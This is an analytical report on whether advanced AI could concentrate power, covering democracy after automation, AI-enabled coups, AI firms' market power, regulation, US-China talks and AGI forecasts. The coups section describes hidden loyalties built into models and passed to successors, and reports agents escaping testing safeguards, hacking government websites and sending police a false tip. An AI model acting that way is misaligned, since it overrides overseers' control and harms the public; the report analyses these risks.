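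Norway is the main reason for hope. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and a critical press. Its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

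That is good evidence that strong institutions can withstand large windfalls. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Norwegians still work, and oil added to the country's existing income rather than replacing it. About 70 percent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers.

### Could people keep power without working?

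Several replies to the pessimists start from existing institutions. Rising unemployment does not in itself remove a parliament's legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone must receive the gains from automation, so voters can decide to redistribute them.

The record of rich democracies supports this confidence. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) concludes from evidence covering 1920 to 2019 that democracies have survived periods of erosion more often than they have collapsed. Even determined demagogues have found it hard to stop parties from competing. Treisman (2021) estimates that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far below that of any democracy that has failed.

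But both works link the survival of democracy to economic conditions. In the past, nearly every rich democracy also needed a large educated workforce, so the data can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of depending on workers. AI could make democracy safer if wealth is what protects it, but if dependence on workers does, the low estimates of risk would no longer apply once automation ended that dependence.

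People might also keep influence by owning shares in the companies that run AI. Owners can vote at shareholder meetings, pay for campaigns and move their money elsewhere, and a state that taxes them has to care about their income. But investments are easier to confiscate than skills, since a government can freeze a brokerage account overnight but can't take away a surgeon's knowledge. Broad ownership would help most in countries where courts already protect property, so it can't fully replace political leverage.

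Retired people show that one group can keep its political influence after it stops working, but not that a whole population would. They vote in large numbers, and politicians who try to cut pensions often regret it. However, they live among workers, who include their children and expect to retire themselves, and a government that took away retired people's votes would face resistance from workers it needs.

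AI could make protest easier as well as harder. Acemoglu and Robinson stress how difficult it is to organise large numbers of people and keep them involved. An AI assistant could explain a 900-page budget to a residents' group, translate its leaflets and keep its campaign going after volunteers lose interest. The same tools would also help governments, and the Chinese evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest suggests that they have the advantage. Organisers in a democracy, however, can also use courts and newspapers. Drago and Laine have some hope for AI that helps people cooperate, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

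Workers also keep some leverage as long as firms can't do without them. In 2024, American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Workers' leverage could even grow for a while, because those at a bottleneck have unusual power. For example, if software ran a whole port except for the work of 20 crane mechanics, those mechanics could shut down the port.

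Only the mechanics would have that power, though, and employers might satisfy them without giving anyone else a say. Dorrell also cites research by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that wages can keep rising if automation is slow but can collapse before all work is automated if automation outpaces investment. Workers might therefore lose their leverage while some tasks still require humans. But even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour still receives 45 percent of national income in 2030, so governments would have large wages to tax and workers would not have lost all their economic leverage.

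### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe in detail how AI could weaken people's influence but give little detail on how people would respond. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In real societies, harm also provokes resistance, which can slow a technology or change its course.

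Workers resisted earlier technologies in the Luddite riots and in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data and strikes over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Jedlička imagines societies splitting into one bloc that lives off the AI industry and another that has lost work or independence because of it.

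Expecting job losses can itself cause political upheaval, just as customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect AI to take their jobs may vote, strike or riot before it does, whether or not AI caused the layoffs they blame on it. Jedlička calls an upheaval that people bring about by anticipating very advanced AI a "social singularity". *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which studies the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, cites research that supports this point. Many citizens have views on whether governments should slow the technology, regulate it or protect certain work, as well as wanting compensation after they lose their jobs.

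Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and global, expecting the European Union's labour protections and China's tight political control to produce different results from the looser American approach. If one country lost its democracy to automation, voters elsewhere could see the danger while their own votes still counted.

The critique exposes a real gap and is a strong reason to doubt that people would steadily lose power. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct effect was short-lived. Conflict could also speed up the loss of power if frightened governments bought more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a country that restrained AI might fall behind its rivals, but they would need to show that the disadvantage was large enough to force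 it to change course.

### The premise that carries the argument

The case for a slow political break depends most on the claim that votes and rights lose their force once rulers no longer need the people who hold them. If this claim is false, democracy could survive even if AI did nearly all work. Norway, the record of rich democracies, and Masi and Ricciuti's study are evidence against it. Ross's findings and the different fates of Oman and Equatorial Guinea support it, though the evidence on oil is disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also supports it, but their best evidence concerns how people gained the vote, and people may need less power to keep a right than to win it.

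None of these cases fully tests the claim, because every government in them relied on human soldiers, police and officials. Useful work also isn't enough to give people political power. They must be able to refuse to do it, and force can take that choice away. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. After emancipation, Black workers were still essential to Southern farming, yet from about 1890 state governments took the vote away from most of them through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence.

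Evidence about who carries out a government's orders is therefore at least as important as evidence about wages. Police officers and soldiers drawn from the population can refuse to fire on their neighbours, which remains an important check on rulers even when few people have jobs. A country could lose that check while it still has full employment if its government automated surveillance and policing before AI could run a factory.

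## Could a few firms, states or leaders gain lasting control?

Someone with automated police and soldiers could take control even while people's work was still valuable. Power could then change hands in months or years rather than gradually over decades. The people who gained control might own an AI company, govern a country with a lead in AI, or run one part of a government that the other parts could no longer stop.

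### Profits, market power and political control

A company makes large profits when it earns far more than it spends. It has market power when it can raise prices without losing many customers to rivals. It has political control when it can make decisions that bind everyone, or reliably stop a government from making them.

Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil around 1880 and made its owners rich, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to break up. The East India Company, by contrast, ruled much of India in the early nineteenth century. It collected taxes and had an army of more than 200,000 men, and the British government took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion.

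An AI company could gain political control without an army if a government came to depend on it. If one company's software ran a country's tax office, power grid and air defences, ministers would hesitate to fine it or refuse its terms. They would have much less to fear if they could switch to another supplier within a month, so a company's political power depends more on how hard it is to replace than on how much it earns.

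### Could one AI company outgrow the rest?

AI companies benefit from economies of scale because training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model that will be out of date in a year, plus $50 on computing for each customer. Its total cost per customer would be $250 with 10 million customers, but $70 with 100 million. The larger company could charge $100 and make a profit of $3 billion, while the smaller one would lose $150 per customer at that price.

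The cost of entry has also risen steeply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Very few organisations can raise that much, and those that can also need chips from an even smaller group of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

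So far, no leading AI developer has escaped competition. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all train large models, as do several Chinese companies. Matching an old model also takes less training every year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching the text prediction of OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, when the model came out. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model's owner doubled its price, many customers could soon get similar quality elsewhere, provided they had access to enough chips.

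Four months matters little to an accountant waiting for a better assistant, but it could matter a great deal to a bank if criminals already had an AI system that was good at breaking into computers. Companies also withhold some of their best systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and was extending access to another 150 organisations. Restricting a dangerous model may be wise, but it was a private company that decided who got access first.

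Low prices can also reduce competition later. Companies that charge little more than it costs to run their models struggle to recover their training costs, and those with the least money may drop out or sell to a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing rules could reduce the number of developers further. A market with three or four dominant developers is therefore quite plausible. A lasting monopoly is less likely while imitation remains this cheap, and a single supplier would find it harder to control a government that can choose among several.

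### When a short lead becomes a large one

No court can break up a country that gets too far ahead in AI. Whether its lead would last depends partly on how quickly the technology is improving. If China followed the same path as the United States six months later, for example, the gap between their capabilities would be larger the faster AI was improving.

| Time AI takes to double in ability | American advantage from a six-month lead |
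|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If AI sped up AI research and the doubling time shrank from a year to a month, the advantage would grow from 1.4 times to 64 times, even though China never fell more than six months behind. If progress slowed because new ideas became harder to find, the advantage from the same six-month lead would shrink towards nothing. Ability has no agreed unit, so the table shows only how the gap would change. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback in AI research is still too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

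A country whose AI software was six months ahead of its rival's would have to turn that software into weapons, factories or successful cyberattacks before it gained more power. To make its control last, it would have to use its advantage before the rival caught up, perhaps by disabling the rival's data centres.

Theft could end the lead sooner. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, so one spy could copy years of work. A rival can also train its own model on the leading model's answers. But a stolen model is of limited use to a country without enough chips to run many copies of it, which is one reason the United States restricts chip sales to China. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He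 said China had ordered few of them because it was developing its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his own government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

The closest precedent is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union caught up with the help of spies. The American monopoly did not stop Moscow from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The comparison may understate the danger from AI, since AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help to design a better version of itself.

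China and Russia also have nuclear weapons now, and can threaten to retaliate however good American software becomes. To escape that threat, the United States would have to find their missile submarines, block their launch orders or shoot down nearly every missile. It would need to be almost certain of success, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong obstacle to conquest, but it does not stop a country from becoming economically dependent on foreign AI, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Deterrence could also fail if a government expected its deterrent to stop working soon and attacked its rival's data centres before then.

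### Could a leader seize power with fewer people?

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed over fences to get in, and many soldiers held back from using force. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

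Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this kind of protection. Seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse, delay or warn others. If AI could do their work, a few people might be enough. A president could openly replace officials and soldiers with systems that obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company could secretly build a loyalty into a model that ministries and the army later adopt, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped train. A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could also use it to do the work of thousands of planners, hackers and propagandists. A plotter would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop a coup, perhaps a few thousand.

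The law offers some protection, but people have to enforce it. South Korea's constitution let lawmakers end martial law, and their vote took effect because soldiers let them hold it and the president's subordinates accepted the result. If machines had guarded the parliament building on the president's orders, the law might have been useless. The law is more effective before anyone tries to seize power, when a parliament can still refuse to pay for a police force that answers only to the president.

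Rival institutions also make a coup harder. An American president who controlled the army's AI would still face Congress, the courts and fifty state governments with their own police. A hidden loyalty in one model would not affect all of these bodies if they used AI from different companies, but it might if they all bought the same model to save money.

AI also depends on people who do physical work. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs. Power station workers could shut down a usurper's computers, and a foreign government could cut off new chips. This dependence protects better against lasting rule than against a coup, because a coup may take only a few days and the plotters could stockpile supplies beforehand.

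Today's AI systems would also be unreliable tools for a coup. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes OpenAI agents that escaped their testing safeguards and hacked government websites, and an Anthropic model that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. A plotter can't rehearse a coup, and one such mistake could expose it. A leader who dismissed the people able to supervise his AI would risk losing power to it. But developers who can't predict what their own models will do may also struggle to find a loyalty that someone has hidden in one.

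The argument that AI could make coups easier is more convincing than any estimate of when it will. A coup in 2026 would still need many soldiers or police officers. That could change within a few years if governments automate those jobs to save money or keep up with rivals, even if nobody is planning a coup at the time.

### Do the companies regulate themselves?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have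 an independent board committee oversee all of this.

The accord can be read as a government adapting quickly. Its text leaves room for turning the promises into law, and the administration has followed up on it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date.

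Yet the companies keep most of the important choices. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed, but the accord gives the government no way to fine it or stop it from releasing a model.

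The administration's choice to leave testing to AI companies reflects policy more than weakness. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration might be able to impose stricter rules if it wanted to, but the longer it leaves testing to the companies, the fewer people it will have who know how to check their claims.

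### Investigators, states and voters

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can compel companies to hand over documents. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported that the FTC was investigating AI developers the day after the companies signed the accord. Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also plans to question executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm if agents they direct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

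This looks like an existing institution applying old powers to a new technology, as courts and regulators eventually did with railways and oil. The FTC can sue companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, but that power does not give it general authority over who controls powerful AI, and it relies on the companies' own records to learn what happened inside them. Ferguson also belongs to the White House's new AI task force. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the Director of National Intelligence leads it and that the vice president and the treasury secretary are members. Engadget describes the group as focused more on American leadership in the industry than on regulation, so Ferguson helps to promote companies he is also investigating.

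State governments can act when the federal government holds back. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. The laws also rely on companies to report their own failures. States provide a real check on the companies, but the federal government may restrict them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

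American public opinion favours firmer control of AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Voters can still act on these views, though they rarely choose a party on this issue alone.

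### Who decides when to stop?

AI developers made some of the year's most important safety decisions themselves. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, Axios reported in August. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

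Pressure from officials, customers and journalists probably influenced these decisions, since a company that expects an investigation has good reason to be careful. If so, the pauses show society adapting before new laws arrive. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even if the company made the right decision in September after making the wrong one in spring, outsiders cannot be sure that its next decision will be right.

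Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In the leaked prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who buy at such a price will expect rapid growth, which makes long pauses in development expensive.

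### What the United States and China agreed

Governments have also begun to deal with each other about AI, without companies leading the talks. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before their next meeting, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

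The presidents met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, as saying that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is a broader but less specific commitment. Neither report describes how either country could check what the other does.

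The dialogue is an early sign of adaptation, since rival governments set up similar channels for nuclear crises. But officials in Washington could warn Beijing about an escaped AI agent only if they knew about it, and they might have to learn of it from the company that built it. The two governments also disagree about binding rules. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation and offered to help developing countries build up their own AI.

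Washington uses its authority over companies most openly when it controls access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes how friction over chips continued through the summit. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, still needs a licence to sell its products to a large market. A government that can enforce such limits has some power over AI firms, even if it chooses to let them test their own models.

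The promise to involve a human in military decisions would offer some protection against an accidental war, but less against a coup. A president could keep the promise by personally approving every operation of an automated army, and there would be no soldiers to refuse his orders.

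## How likely is each scenario, and what would tell them apart?

No major forecast gives a probability for a structural break. Forecasters choose events that are easier to define, such as AI outperforming skilled professionals, and their central dates range from 2028 to the next century. The dates vary partly because the forecasts cover different events and partly because forecasters disagree, with much of the disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

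### When might very capable AI arrive?

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict definition of AGI. A system on sale to customers must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Combined with the 80 percent chance that it happens at all, that gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Superforecasters expected it slightly earlier, in 2047.

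The exact question was whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so respondents also had to predict one another's opinions. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had revised an earlier report after an error involving a question framed this way.

The panel also compared AI's likely importance in 2040 with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as farming, a "technology of the millennium". Of the panel's forecasts, this is the closest to a probability of a structural break. It is higher than the estimated chance of AGI by 2039, so many experts may think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. But the comparison is rough, because the 35 percent is an average and the AGI estimate comes from medians.

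Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter them, gave earlier dates. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a handful of tests, and October 2032 for a "general AI system", which must also pass harder tests, including a robotic one.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), from the news site AI Productivity, reports Lifland's median as mid-2030. The group's August update shortened its forecasts slightly. Brendan Halstead, a new contributor, gave a 60 percent chance of an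 automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

In that update, AI Futures Project also explains a simple model behind these dates. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks the gain above 1. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. Then

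months to go = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ (speed-up today − 1))

The gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date would be around May 2028. If programmers were only 4 percent faster today, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If they were four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it would be autumn 2027. The dates from these very different estimates of today's speed-up are less than three years apart. The forecast would be wrong by much more if the gain stopped doubling before AI could do the last tasks.

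The group gets similar dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the same people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge a possible bias towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, so AI could arrive later than predicted even if the group's technical judgement is right.

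### What would it do to the economy?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a team led by the economist Ezra Karger surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts.

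Economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed them between October 2025 and February 2026. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what they expected if it happened:

| If AI progress is rapid | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, a year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
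| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

These effects are surprisingly small for machines that can do most of what people do. Wladawsky-Berger calculates that annual growth of 3.5 percent would make the American economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds 32 percent by 2030 without any robots.

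The economists also disagreed widely. Their forecasts for the share of adults in the workforce in 2050 under rapid progress ranged from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61 percent at the 90th, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* (2026). Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) explains that two economists can both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and still disagree radically about its effects on output and jobs. They differ over how fast firms would adopt AI, whether new jobs would replace old ones and how governments would respond. An AI breakthrough would therefore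 settle much less of the argument than people outside economics might expect.

### Why are the forecasts so far apart?

The definition of a milestone can alone move its forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, was drafted mostly by AI models. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for automating all labour was 2116. Changing only the wording of a question could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Kokotajlo's 2028 and the expert panel's 2050 also refer to different milestones. An AI company could stop needing programmers long before anyone could buy a system that beats nearly all lawyers, accountants and managers.

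Shared definitions and data don't remove the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions. For example, a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task had not drawn closer, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

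It is also too early to tell which forecasters have the best long-range record, because hardly any long-range AI forecasts have come due. The short-range record is mixed. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected AI to solve 88 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of the year, and it solved 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In spring 2026, the median forecast among the institute's experts was that by December AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. By 8 May, METR had measured 3.1 hours.

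Together, the forecasts suggest that an economic break before 2030 is unlikely but far from impossible. They don't settle whether one will happen in the 2030s, and they barely cover political power.

### How is AI 2027 doing?

Few scenarios are detailed enough to check month by month, but *AI 2027* is one of them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments that take ten months in the scenario take about fifteen in reality.

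The average covers very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the grade to 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power. In August the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It also admitted a clear miss. The story has China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened.

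A serious objection to the February grade appeared on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on that measure the group scored actual progress at 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied on the blog that the score was low mostly because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that improvement since then had been about as fast as expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly. He also described the result as a pace 17 percent slower than predicted, which would be a far better score, so the graders have not explained the number consistently.

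Their defence is a reasonable account of the trend, but the objection still weakens the average as evidence for a break, because revenue and computing power could grow on schedule without any feedback loop. Another commenter on the blog observed that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards. Accurate predictions about the ordinary progress are weak evidence that the leap will follow.

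The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are a harder test:

| Measure | *AI 2027* pace, end of 2026 | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Over $65 billion for Anthropic by July, a source told Reuters |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion sought by OpenAI in September |
| Task length at 80% reliability | About three working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes in May |
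| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | No agreed measurement |

Customers are paying even more for AI than the story predicted, while AI's measured ability to work reliably on long tasks is far below what it predicted. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap, but METR's tasks are becoming too short to measure them well.

Sceptics have also made predictions with deadlines. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, and will not greatly speed up software projects. In a comment on it, a member of the *AI 2027* team agreed with most of the list as the median outcome, because *AI 2027* described faster progress than about 80 percent of the futures they thought possible. Few people on either side would therefore be surprised if AI had not reached these levels by the end of 2027.

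### What both camps agree on

Researchers from both camps met in July 2025 at a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen revised. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

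Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. As AI takes over one task, people will move to others, research will speed up but not dramatically, and industries will hand over work gradually. Both groups also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone and must learn through slow contact with the real world. The *AI 2027* team thinks it will probably arrive within ten years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

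Several of the statement's predictions can now be partly checked. All five writers thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. Scores are rising quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, was below 1 percent in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with extra software for managing its memory. But in February OpenAI stopped relying on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after finding faulty tests in most of the 138 problems it audited. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that a benchmark may not measure the work it represents.

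None of the five would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Nobody can check that yet, but the failures of 2026 make it plausible. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The statement's claim that AI won't be able to work alone for long periods before strong AGI now looks weaker, because Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in 2026 that agents can do so on some tasks.

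The five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction now looks doubtful for mathematics but still reasonable for experimental science. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, though it warned that the others could contain errors. The same model produced OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues' median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2040. In laboratory science, Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

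They agree on more policy than their dispute over dates suggests. They regard alignment as unsolved and want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting today's AI control nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions. They support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and want governments to watch for a company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret. They also think the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good.

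If both camps expect similar things before strong AGI, most news until then will do little to show which is right. Lifland disputes the extreme version of this point. He expects evidence to favour one view well before strong AGI, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully and may not change their minds.

### How far should evidence move anyone?

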